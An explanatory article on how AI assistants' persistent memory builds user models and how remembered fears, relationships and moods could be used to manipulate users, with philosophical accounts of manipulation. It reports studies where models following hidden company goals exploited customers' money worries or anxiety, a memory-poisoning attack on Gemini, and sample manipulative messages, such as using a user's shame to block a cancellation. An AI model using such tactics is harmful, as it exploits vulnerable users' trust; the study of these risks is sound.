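# Persistent Memory, Long Conversation Histories and Manipulative Leverage in AI Assistants

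## How does an assistant come to know its user?

An AI assistant is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Some assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are general-purpose, and people bring them code, homework, medical worries and quarrels at work. Others are companion chatbots, which people use for a continuing personal relationship. Until a few years ago, these programs usually started each new conversation with no information from earlier ones. Many assistants now have persistent memory, meaning that they store information about a user and reuse it in later conversations.

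An assistant with memory can fit its advice to people's circumstances without making them explain themselves again. Its memory also collects in one place what a person fears, whom they rely on and how they responded to earlier advice. A persuader with that knowledge could choose a better moment, a more convincing argument or a more sensitive vulnerability to exploit. Leverage is the added power to change someone's beliefs or actions that comes from knowing them. How much leverage an assistant can have depends first on what it can know.

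Self-disclosure is when a user tells the assistant something personal. Personalisation is when the assistant changes a response because of what it knows about the user. The user model is everything an assistant has stored or can infer about one person, whether in written notes or in the internal state of the network.

### The context window

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, because conversations do not change its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Any information it has about the user must therefore be in the text of the current request or be inferred from that text and general knowledge. The request must fit within the context window, which is the most text the model can process at once. A conversation seems continuous because the application resends the whole thread with every new message. In effect, the model processes the first nine exchanges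 from scratch before it writes the tenth reply.

*AgentMemBench* (2026) likens the context window to human working memory and gives its size for two models that are now old: 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for GPT-4 Turbo and 200,000 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A conversation of that length is the fullest source an assistant can have on someone, because it holds the person's exact words, the assistant's replies and the person's reactions to them. But models find information less reliably when it is far from either end of a long text, an effect researchers call "lost in the middle", and the text doesn't carry over to a new conversation by itself. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (2025) recounts that early memory systems pasted the old conversation into the new prompt; later ones mostly store something shorter.

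*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the usual arrangement. The memory of user $u$ is a set of short texts, $\mathcal{M}_u = \{m_1, \dots, m_n\}$. When the user asks a question $q$, the application joins the two into one prompt, $p = [\mathcal{M}_u \parallel q]$, and the model $f_\theta$ produces a response $y \sim f_\theta(\cdot \mid p)$. The same $f_\theta$ serves every user. Everything specific to one person is in $\mathcal{M}_u$ and $q$, so the quality of the stored texts matters a great deal.

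### From a remark to a stored note

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system as having three parts: it extracts snippets from a conversation, retrieves the relevant ones later, and formats them into the context of the new request. Many systems also merge their notes from time to time.

In a hypothetical case, a user who has heard rumours of a reorganisation writes in March, "I'm scared of losing my job, and my sister says I overreact." The assistant replies that the rumours don't mean the user will be made redundant, and suggests talking to the manager. While the conversation stays open, the context window holds both messages and whatever the user writes next.

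Extraction is a separate call to a language model, with an instruction to pick out what is worth keeping. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) explains that the system divides the dialogue into windows, by turn, session or topic, and runs the same extraction prompt on each. The prompt's wording determines what is kept. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) reproduces a set of instructions that researchers wrote for evaluating Mem0, a widely used memory system. The instructions are to record "emotional states and reactions", mental health, family planning and career hopes, and to use only the user's messages, not the assistant's. An extractor following them should record the March remark and leave out the assistant's sensible reply.

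The result might be two notes: "User is afraid of losing their job" and "User's sister thinks the user overreacts." In Mem0's design, according to *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), a second model call then compares each candidate with similar stored notes and chooses to add, update or delete. Nothing false has entered the store so far, but the rumours have been lost, and perhaps the date. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, and *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) uses information theory to explain why. If $X$ is the original conversation, $Z$ a compressed version of it and $A$ the answer to some future question, then $I(A;Z) \le I(A;X)$, so the compressed version can't contain more information about the answer than the original did. The system has to compress before anyone knows what the question will be, and it tends to lose small details such as negations, timestamps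 and options the person had rejected.

Compression can also make a note sound more certain than the remark it records. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) fed constructed workplace conversations to two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem. Early in each conversation, somebody mentioned in passing that a colleague, Alice, had become an administrator. If a later message in the same session corrected this, both products updated their record. If the change happened outside the conversation, both kept an unqualified statement of Alice's promotion in all four test sessions, with no indication of how old it was. In a companion test, a plain store that kept the original wording also kept its tentative phrasing. These few hand-built scenarios show that the problem can occur, but not how common it is. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) cites frequency data from an earlier blind-labelled collection of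 memory writes, in which 55% of notes drawn from conversational hearsay lost the claim's hedge, attribution or date, compared with 7% of notes drawn from business email. The way people talk to assistants about their lives is much closer to conversational hearsay than to business email.

In the invented case, the sister's remark is the easiest part to record wrongly. "My sister says I overreact" reports one person's opinion, which the user may well have been disputing. If the extractor drops the attribution, the note becomes "User tends to overreact", which presents that opinion as a trait of the user. An extractor may also infer far more than the user told the assistant. *MemGuard* (2026) has a category for such stored inferences, with the sample note "User has anxiety disorder."

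An assistant can also add to the facts by joining them. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, give the example of a user who moved to Boston "because of the new job", where the history may support the move and the job but not the "because". They audited 400 unedited notes from two collections of long dialogues. Many notes that looked unsupported proved sound when the auditors searched more of the earlier conversation, but between 17% and 21% remained unsupported. Language models did the labelling, with blinded adjudication where two of them disagreed, so the exact share is a little uncertain. Roughly one note in five is still a lot, because the assistant will treat these notes as fact in later conversations.

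Memory systems then synthesize the facts they have extracted. In the system that *Thinking Ahead* (2026) describes, once 50 new facts have accumulated, a language model groups those that are close in meaning and time and rewrites each group as a single fact. Other systems build layers, from small facts up to an overall profile. *RGMem* (2025), which proposes one such design, traces what happens to five correct facts about a trip to London and one that the model had made up, a romantic weekend in Paris. The design keeps dominant patterns and filters out outliers. This should work against a one-off invention, but it offers less protection against a recurring misreading. If the extractor records every grumble about work as anxiety, the dominant pattern will be that the user is anxious.

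In September the user asks whether to accept a new project from their manager. The system converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near one another, and fetches the nearest notes, which are about the job. (Some assistants skip the search and insert every note they have.) The model then receives two bullet points above the question, one stating that the user is afraid of losing their job and the other that the user tends to overreact. The search measures only similarity, so it can't check whether the fear has passed. The prompt also doesn't show that the second note came from a sister's complaint six months earlier.

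### What people state and what a model infers

The information described so far began with something the user chose to tell the assistant. The other source is inference from the user's topics, vocabulary, spelling or assumptions. In the March message, the user mentions a fear, a sister and the sister's opinion. A reader could infer that the user has a job, stays in touch with family and perhaps doubts their own judgement.

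In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) measured both sources in real ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model classified 1.24 million messages and found personal information in 34.5% of them. A quarter of the flagged messages concerned jobs and education, and 11.6% concerned mental state, personality and mood, or about one in twenty-five of all messages. Users rarely stated their age or gender outright. On average, the first half of a history contained 52% of the disclosures, so an assistant with memory keeps learning about its user as the history grows.

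The researchers then removed the messages in which users gave demographic details about themselves and asked an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, to guess each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages. They scored the guesses by weighted F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong guesses and missed cases.

| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest group | Conventional classifier | Language model |
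|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

When the language model identified country or gender correctly, the first 5% of the history was usually enough. The country result was partly due to obvious clues, such as Brazilians mostly writing in Portuguese. For age, the model barely beat the conventional classifier. The language model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It treated technical topics as evidence that a user was a man and fluent English as evidence that a user was American. It classified nearly half of the women as men and identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over.

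Other results are less impressive. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), the language model Kimi guessed users' demographic traits from ordinary conversations. It did better than always naming the most common group for gender and English proficiency, but not for age or marital status. One likely reason Zaman and Garimella found stronger results is that they had more messages per person. Their donors had sent roughly a thousand each on average, so even 5% of a history can include dozens of messages. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) also cites research in which the leakage of personal attributes grows over repeated interactions. Inference therefore matters more for an assistant with months of history than for one with a new user.

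### The user model inside the network

An assistant can infer something about its user without writing it in any note or reply. As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which contain some information about the writer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses "user model" to mean the set of inferences a language model makes about the user during their interaction. These inferences are the hidden part of the user model in the wider sense given above.

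The standard tool for finding a model of the user inside a network is the probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict an attribute such as the user's gender from the network's activations alone. Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *What Kind of User Are You?*, report directions in the activations of several open chatbots that correspond to such attributes, and probes reached 100% accuracy in Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández's *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025). These results now look like weaker evidence of a user model than they did. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-examined probes that Chen's group had trained in 2024 on Llama-2-Chat, and predicted the same attributes from word and letter patterns in the conversations, without a language model. This method was 92% to 98% accurate for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, about as good as the probes. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat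 itself had written the conversations while playing users of a given type, so the type was plain from the wording. Garg concludes that the probes' scores cannot establish whether the network holds a user model.

Editing the activations gives better evidence than reading them. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses two frozen copies of the same model. One copy processes a conversation. A small trained map compresses its activations into 128 numbers, and a second map writes those numbers into the other copy, whose prompt contains only a multiple-choice question about the user. Information from the conversation can therefore reach the second copy only through the 128 numbers. Training adjusts both maps until the second copy gives the answers that the model gives with the conversation in its prompt. The questions covered 13 attributes, including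 emotional state (neutral, stressed, frustrated, angry, sad or excited) and how far the user trusts AI. Apart from adversarial prompts, most of the training conversations came from real chats.

The researchers could then edit the 128 numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, pushing them towards a different kind of user flipped 78% of the answers about that attribute, compared with 21% when the researchers steered the raw activations and 13% for a random push of equal size. The edits were imprecise, since they also flipped 37% of the answers about other attributes, and the method's advantage was smaller in the two other models. Edits also affected free writing, changing a film recommendation and the protagonist of a story, and altering the user's inferred intent changed how often the model refused requests. When a conversation gives no particular clues about the user, all three models default to a European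 man with a middle income who is apolitical and emotionally neutral. Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on explicit cues, as in *Reading Between the Prompts*, dropped from near-perfect scores to about 0.4 on natural conversations, which is another reason to treat the early figures as out of date.

The study covers small models and only those attributes that the researchers chose in advance, and it leaves long interactions for later. A network also does not necessarily use everything its activations contain. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), probes could partly recover the gender of the name at the end of a message, yet the name had no effect on the answers, although the style of the message did.

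Larger commercial models show traces of the same thing. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to put activations into words and another to rebuild the activations from those words. They used the pair to find out why an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English message in Russian. Well before the reply began, the descriptions repeatedly identified Russian as the user's first language. This was baseless, and the researchers traced it to faulty training data. Such descriptions often get details wrong, so they are better treated as hypotheses than as a transcript, but in this case the training data supported them. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*, report that models can even identify some individual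 authors from writing style alone, and that some models, including Claude Sonnet 5, can behave differently when the user appears to be a well-known AI researcher.

The model rebuilds this internal picture of the user at each call from whatever is in the context window, including any stored notes. If the extractor recorded an impression of the user's temperament in March, the model in September takes that impression as given and bases its new picture partly on it.

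## How could remembered details be used to influence someone?

By September, the assistant in the hypothetical case has saved two notes about the user: they are afraid of losing their job, and they tend to overreact. These notes become leverage only when the assistant uses them to decide what to ask of the user (targeting), how to word the request (framing) and when to make it (timing).

The sequence starts with a disclosure, such as the remark in March. The assistant then has to infer a weak point from it, a subject or situation in which the person is easier to sway than usual. Someone who is scared of losing a job might pay for reassurance without checking whether it is worth the price. Users don't have to state such things outright. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) cites research in which language models inferred depression,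 stress and suicidal thoughts from text. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* describes a tool that draws inferences from a person's exported chat history and gives each one a confidence level and a sensitivity score. The tool is meant to show people what a model could infer about them, but a persuader could use the same scores to find the most sensitive inferences and target those first.

An assistant can also use one disclosure to draw out the next. Calo (2014), writing about online sellers in *Digital Market Manipulation*, calls this practice disclosure "ratcheting" and cites experiments in which people were more likely to answer a personal question if the computer first offered a fact about itself.

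The system then stores what it has learned. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries donated by ChatGPT users. They used GPT-4o to label the entries, and it found psychological information in 52%. One entry recorded a "fear of failure", particularly about major career decisions. Users had explicitly asked for only 4% of the entries, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same share among 7,051 memory updates. Many people may therefore not know that the system has stored a worry they mentioned in passing.

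The last step is to make a request that exploits the person's weak point. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this step alone, using a detail from the current message instead of a stored one. In the opening example, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. With no other instructions, the model recommended the refund in all 20 samples. When the airline's hidden instructions told it to promote the voucher, the model gave the customer's tight finances as the reason to take the voucher.

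### What each kind of detail adds

Suppose the company behind the assistant earns a commission on a £40-a-month career-coaching plan, and the user's union gives the same advice free. Without memory, the assistant can only add a general offer to its answers: "We also have a coaching plan for £40 a month, if you'd like support at work."

An assistant can use a remembered fear to choose a product that the user might buy without much thought. When the user asks about the new project, the assistant could add, "You've been afraid of losing your job since March. For £40 a month, the coaching plan would make sure you're ready." Without the note about that fear, it would have no reason to offer coaching rather than a language course or a budgeting app. The assistant could influence the user this way without lying, just by not mentioning the union.

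Jiang and colleagues measured how often models exploit what customers tell them. They wrote customer messages in pairs that differed by one sentence, for example that money was extremely tight or that money was not an issue. They counted a reply as exploitative if it used that sentence as a reason, or as pressure, to accept what the company wanted. Across nine open models, a hidden goal raised exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for those with no money worries. The corresponding gap between anxious and calm customers was 6.7 points. In the newest Gemini model they tested, the gaps were 21.6 points for money and 19.4 for anxiety. Exploitative replies mostly promised relief to anxious customers, and mostly told customers short of money that the cost was really a saving or an investment. By contrast, GPT-6.1-sol promoted the company's option in at most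 2.1% of replies, whatever its instructions.

Details about a user's relationships can help an assistant frame a request, especially in ways that weaken other people's influence. Suppose the user wants to ask their sister before signing up. An assistant that knew nothing about her could reply, "There's no need to wait. Why not decide tonight?" If it remembered the March remark, it could write, "She'll probably tell you that you're overreacting again. You know your workplace better than she does, so why not decide tonight?" Both replies make the same request, but the second makes a sensible precaution feel like giving in to a critic. Jiang and colleagues also tested customers who had nobody to talk to. When models exploited this, their most common tactic was to present the assistant as someone to rely on. In the open models, though, the hidden goal did not lead to more exploitation of isolated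 customers than of customers with family and friends.

Knowing a user's mood is most useful for timing an offer. Suppose a user writes at eleven at night, "Awful meeting. I think my manager hates me." The assistant sympathises and adds, "You could start the coaching plan tonight for £40 a month." An assistant that didn't know the user's mood might make the same offer on a quiet morning, below an answer about spreadsheets, when it is easy to ignore.

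Long before chatbots, advertisers had the idea of targeting people at vulnerable moments. *Making Vulnerability* (Tseng, 2025) recounts that in 2013 the marketing firm PHD reported that women tend to feel less attractive on Monday mornings and advised advertisers to target them then, which caused outrage. That advice treated all women alike. Calo expected companies to go further and record the circumstances in which a particular customer had acted against their own interest, then wait for those circumstances to return. An assistant with a long conversation history has the material for such a record. Its written notes are less useful for this, at least in the ChatGPT data that Dash and colleagues studied, where 73% of the entries with psychological content recorded a desire and only 14% an emotion. A persuader would probably have to learn the pattern from old conversations and infer the person's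 current mood from their latest messages.

An assistant can also use a person's past reactions to choose arguments that are likely to persuade them. For example, a user may have ignored two suggestions that cited statistics and followed two that cited a professional. The assistant could then write, "Employment lawyers recommend getting coaching before a reorganisation." Without that history, it would have to guess, and might open with "Nine out of ten members recommend our coaching plan", which this user would probably ignore.

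Choosing the wrong kind of appeal can make a person less likely to comply than if no appeal were made. In *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, Kaptein and van Halteren (2012) distinguish what a request is meant to achieve from how it is made, such as by appealing to authority or to what other people do. They cite earlier work in which appeals to authority increased compliance on average but could backfire for up to 35% of people. Their own system kept a "persuasion profile" of how each person had responded to each kind of appeal and updated it after every attempt.

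The assistant can also choose which past episodes to mention. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, give the example of an assistant reminding someone that they felt worse the last time they skipped the gym for three weeks. That could be good advice. But the person has probably forgotten most of the conversations that the assistant can search, so they can't easily tell whether the episode is typical or whether the assistant left out others that suggest the opposite. The paper is theoretical and includes no measurements, but the imbalance it describes follows directly from how memory systems work.

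How easily someone is persuaded may depend as much on the situation as on the person. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that susceptibility varied with framing and context, that authority and emotional appeals had the strongest effects, and that some effects were still present a week later. If so, a note that a user is "easily persuaded" would be less useful to a persuader than a record of when the user was persuaded and what persuaded them.

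### Adapting to bodily signals

In the coaching example, the user's words reveal their mood, but a watch or headset could reveal it without any words. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot that secretly received such signals would be more persuasive. The 24 participants, recruited through university channels, wore a virtual-reality headset and each had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes. The chatbot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, and argued against opinions that the participants had chosen from a list covering subjects such as education and social media.

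In two of the four conversations, the chatbot received measures of how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn. It was also told to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. In the other two, it received neither the signals nor those instructions. Participants learned about the sensing only halfway through, after one conversation of each kind.

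Before they were told, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without it, a difference of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). The researchers also measured changes in opinion by comparing participants' agreement with each statement before and after the conversation. This effect was smaller, with sensing associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points towards the chatbot's side on a seven-point scale (0.06 to 1.07). Participants moved at least one point in that direction in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and 12 of 46 without it (26%). These opinion figures pool the conversations before and after the announcement, so they don't measure the effect of hidden sensing alone.

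After the announcement, the advantage in felt persuasiveness shrank to 0.33 points, which could be due to chance, but the researchers found no clear change in how far sensing shifted opinions. The announcement always came halfway through, so its effect can't be separated from that of the order of the conversations. One participant said that even after the announcement, they couldn't tell what the chatbot was doing with the signals.

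The sample is small, and the study doesn't establish that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly. The signals and the instructions to adapt always came together, so either could have produced the difference. With sensing, an average of 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without, and a more assertive manner may have been part of what participants found persuasive. The study also only partly tests timing, because the chatbot adjusted its tone from turn to turn but did not choose when to start a conversation or raise a subject. To test the late-night coaching offer, researchers would need to make the same offer in the same words at different moments.

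### Four conditions

Martin (2022) argues in *Manipulation, Privacy, and Choice* that a firm is in a position to manipulate people when it knows their weaknesses and has access to their decisions. In Martin's account, manipulation also requires that the firm's interests differ from the person's and that its tactic is hidden. This suggests that an assistant's remembered details can harm a user in this way only if four conditions hold: the assistant has relevant information, it serves an aim that departs from the user's interest, it has an occasion to act, and the user doesn't notice or can't resist.

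If the assistant doesn't know about the user's fear, the company still wants to sell coaching, but the assistant can only make its general offer. That offer may succeed, as ordinary advertising sometimes does, but memory adds nothing to it. Deleting the notes keeps the assistant from knowing about the fear only if the user doesn't reveal it again in the current conversation.

The same notes can help the user if the aim matches the user's interest. An assistant that remembers the fear can mention the union's free advice, and one that remembers the sister can suggest asking her. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how much the aim matters. The researchers gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases or personal problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated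 the options before and after talking with an agent built on GPT-4o for at least ten turns.

Every agent had the participant's personality scores. The neutral agent was told to benefit the user, while the manipulative agent was told to consider the user's vulnerabilities and earned points for steering the user towards a harmful option. In the personal problems, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative agent and 12.8% with the neutral one. For purchases, the figure was about 62% with the manipulative agent, while the paper gives both 28% and 36% for the neutral one. A third agent that also had a list of established psychological tactics did no better than the plain manipulative one. Different instructions therefore led to very different results, even though the agents had the same kind of information about their users. The choices were imaginary and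 nothing was at stake, so the percentages may not carry over to real ones.

The assistant also needs a decision that is still open and that it can affect. If the user has already signed up for the union's scheme, the assistant can no longer use the fear recorded in the notes to influence that decision. An assistant that only answers payroll questions could hold the same notes for years without using them.

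Finally, the user must fail to notice the influence or be unable to resist it. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, about 86% of people found the manipulative agent helpful. They weren't asked about hidden motives, and only 13% of those making purchases and 8% of those with personal problems mentioned signs of one. Looking for a hidden motive may not help much. Jiang and colleagues had two annotators judge whether a company's goal lay behind replies written to hide it. The annotators were right 56% and 66% of the time, and guessing would be right about half the time.

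A user who notices an attempt to influence them can compare the coaching plan with the union's advice, and the attempt will usually fail. But noticing isn't always enough. Calo imagines a doughnut shop that texts a dieter when they are least likely to resist, and such a text could work even though the dieter knows it is an advertisement.

People can also resist influence without detecting any manipulation. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. They liked the AI's advice better than the human's, but neither changed how they split the money. The study didn't test manipulation, since the advice was open and involved no deception, but it shows that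 people can like an assistant's advice without being swayed by it.

### Who might hold the aim?

The simplest possibility is that the company running the assistant uses remembered details to influence its customers. In their tests, Jiang and colleagues put the company's aim in one sentence of the system prompt, the standing instructions a business writes for its assistant, which customers never see. Fourteen of the 15 models followed it to some extent. The nine open models promoted the company's option in 54.1% of replies, and in 69.3% when the prompt also included an offer of points for success and an instruction to consider what the customer believed, wanted and feared. A business can do this without having built the model or knowing anything about psychology.

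Even if the company is honest, an outsider could also use an assistant's memory to influence the user. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) gives the example of an attacker planting a memory that makes Google's Gemini always recommend investing in a particular crowdfunding project. Such a memory can sit unused for weeks before the system retrieves it, and according to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), a prominent enough memory can override the user's explicit request.

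A model using remembered details to pursue its own aims is the hardest case to establish. The open models that Jiang and colleagues tested promoted the same option in 13.9% of replies even when nobody had given them a goal. This is weak evidence that they had aims of their own, because the option was the one that the model had not favoured when first asked, and what the customer disclosed may sometimes have been a good reason to change the recommendation. A model could still acquire a harmful aim in training, for instance if manipulative replies earn better ratings.

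How to remove a manipulative aim depends on where it came from. A company can quickly delete a sentence from its system prompt. If the aim came from a planted memory, someone has to find that memory among one user's notes. An aim learned in training is part of the weights that serve every user, so removing it means changing the model.

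## When does helpful use of remembered information become manipulation?

An assistant that has stored a note about a user's fear of losing their job can use it to push a paid coaching plan or to mention the union's free advice. Most people would call only the sales pitch manipulative. Both replies rely on the same note, so the difference must lie in how the assistant uses it, and philosophers disagree about what that difference is.

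The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that people usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which changes someone's mind by giving them reasons, and with coercion, which uses force or threats that leave them no reasonable alternative. But a good deal of influence is none of the three. Someone who dresses up for a job interview wants to impress the interviewer, and few people would call that manipulation, even though the suit is hardly evidence of how they will work. A definition of manipulation therefore has to be narrower than influence without reasons.

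Every good adviser tailors advice to the person, so tailoring alone can't make the use of remembered information manipulative. A doctor who knows that a patient fears needles explains a blood test differently, and an accountant advises a bankrupt client differently from a millionaire, because the same advice would fail at least one of them.

That reply is correct, but it doesn't justify every kind of tailoring. An adviser can fit advice to what would be good for a person or to what would sway them. An assistant does have to frame its answer somehow, and some people defend nudges (subtle, non-coercive ways of steering a choice) on similar grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers them with the example of a packed train. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle one of them to shove a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

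### Three memories, each used well and badly

Suppose a user once told the assistant that they were terrified of dying like their father, whose cancer doctors found too late. Months later, the user mentions that they haven't answered an invitation to a free screening test. The assistant could write, "You told me that doctors found your father's cancer late. This test looks for the same kind, and it's free. Shall I help you book it?" Or it could promote a health plan that consists of weekly articles about diet by writing, "After what happened to your father, do you really want to leave this to chance? Our health plan watches over you for £15 a month."

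Another user works nights, has returned the last three things they bought after a shift, and says they can't think straight at that hour. The assistant could suggest waiting until the afternoon to pay for a full shopping basket. It could also wait until the end of a shift to offer a £200 upgrade, possibly without saying anything false.

A user who has told an assistant they are ashamed of giving up on things might ask for help finishing a course. The assistant could remind them why they enrolled and how little is left. When the same user tries to cancel their subscription to the assistant, it could write, "You told me you're ashamed of always giving up. Are you going to do it again?"

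### What makes the bad versions bad?

The night-shift offer best fits the view that manipulation is hidden influence. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as influence that people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. In their account, online manipulation works by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how people make decisions. The night worker sees the upgrade offer but not why it arrived at seven in the morning. To find out, they would have to compare it with offers from other days, which hardly anyone keeps track of.

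The message about shame is hard to reconcile with this view, because the assistant quotes the user's own words and obviously wants them to keep paying. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the same objection with nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which are hard to miss. One fix is to require only that the aim be hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that exposes manipulative tactics to users, similarly defines manipulation by an AI system as covertly steering someone towards an objective that the system hides from them. This definition covers the health plan if the user doesn't know that the assistant is there to sell it, but it still doesn't cover the message about shame or a teenager who nags for a new phone.

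*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation by the state of mind the influencer tries to produce. To manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for those states. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. This account explains the difference between the two cancer messages well. The screening message links a reasonable fear to something that could reduce the danger, while the sales message increases the same fear and links it to articles about diet. Neither says anything false about the father, so checking the stored note for accuracy would not distinguish them. The message about shame also counts as manipulative, because cancelling a subscription is nothing to be ashamed of.

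The night worker is a harder case for Noggle's original account, because a tired person can buy something without any false belief or misplaced emotion. Noggle's later theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, treats manipulation as getting someone to make a mistake, which includes acting against their own better judgement. Getting the night worker to buy would then count as manipulation, though whether all pressure works that way is disputed. Proponents of such views also disagree about whether the state of mind must actually be faulty or only seem faulty to the manipulator. The first version is easier to apply to an assistant, because anyone can check whether the health plan reduces the risk of cancer, but it is much harder to establish what a language model takes to be a bad reason.

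Other philosophers think of manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. Faden, Beauchamp and King (1986), whom the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, imagine a doctor who makes it clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced but takes the drug to keep the doctor happy. The message about shame similarly makes it unpleasant to leave. Most of these writers claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation among several. Rudinow (1978) adds that pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator directs it at a supposed weakness that will make the person unable to resist. Memory can help an assistant meet this condition, because a stored note about someone's shame lets it target that person specifically, whereas "Are you sure you want to cancel?" puts a little pressure on everybody.

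These accounts were developed mainly with human manipulators in mind. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) proposes examining four aspects of an AI system's behaviour: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to change people if doing so would help it score better on whatever its training or design rewards. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, which shows what the system's choices affect and how those effects lead to its reward. For the health plan, the path runs from the message to the user's fear, then to a purchase, and then to the reward, so the system has an incentive to raise the fear.

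*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats a system as having intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This test separates a systematic pattern from an accident, and it doesn't require a mind like a person's. Carroll and colleagues' definition of manipulation combines incentive, intent and covertness, and does not require harm. They also point out that a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to change them. If so, memory may strengthen an assistant's incentive to manipulate as well as its ability, because knowing someone's weak points makes them easier to influence.

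| Message | Hidden influence | Faulty state of mind | Pressure | Incentive, intent and covertness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of cancer used to suggest a free test | No | No | No | No |
| Fear of cancer used to sell the health plan | Only if the sales motive is hidden | Yes | A little | Only if the sales motive is hidden |
| Upgrade offered after a night shift | Yes | Only on Noggle's later theory | No | Yes |
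| Shame used to stop a cancellation | No | Yes | Yes | No, because nothing is covert |

No column identifies all of the bad messages as manipulative. One solution, which several philosophers adopt, is to combine two accounts and call influence manipulative if it meets either one. Cohen (2025), whose book the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, gives up on a strict definition and lists features that make influence more or less manipulative, including exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, lack of transparency and unwanted effects on the target. Barnhill (2022) suggests that for many practical purposes people don't need to agree on a definition. They can identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether that sort of influence is a problem. This is probably the best advice for someone designing an assistant, who can decide whether to allow offers at the end of a night shift without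 settling whether they count as manipulation.

### Cases that divide the accounts

Influence can be manipulative even when it is open. A betting company's assistant might write to a user, "You told me you can never resist a free bet, so here's one." The user knows what the assistant remembers, what the message is meant to achieve and how the offer is supposed to work, and may still accept. The message is not manipulative under hidden-influence accounts. It is under Rudinow's account, because it plays on a weakness, and under Noggle's later theory if the user acts against their own better judgement. Rudinow's and Noggle's accounts are more convincing here, because a person who confides a weakness to an assistant has not agreed to let the assistant use it against them.

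A hidden nudge can also benefit the user. Suppose an assistant has stored the fact that someone avoids anything medical, so it waits until they are in a good mood to mention a necessary operation, and then describes it as having a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear the survival figure. This is manipulation on the hidden-influence account, but not on a definition that requires harm. Many philosophers hold that such manipulation is wrong in some respect even when the benefit outweighs the wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of manipulating a friend so that she doesn't return to an abusive partner. This may be justified overall, but helping her honestly would have been better.

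An assistant can nearly always be honest by giving both figures and saying why it is raising the subject. This openness also matters because the assistant's idea of what would benefit the user comes partly from stored notes, which the user's own words don't always support. The user can correct a mistaken note only if they know about the nudge it led to. For example, if the assistant explains, "I waited to mention this because I have a note that medical subjects upset you", the user can reply that the note is wrong.

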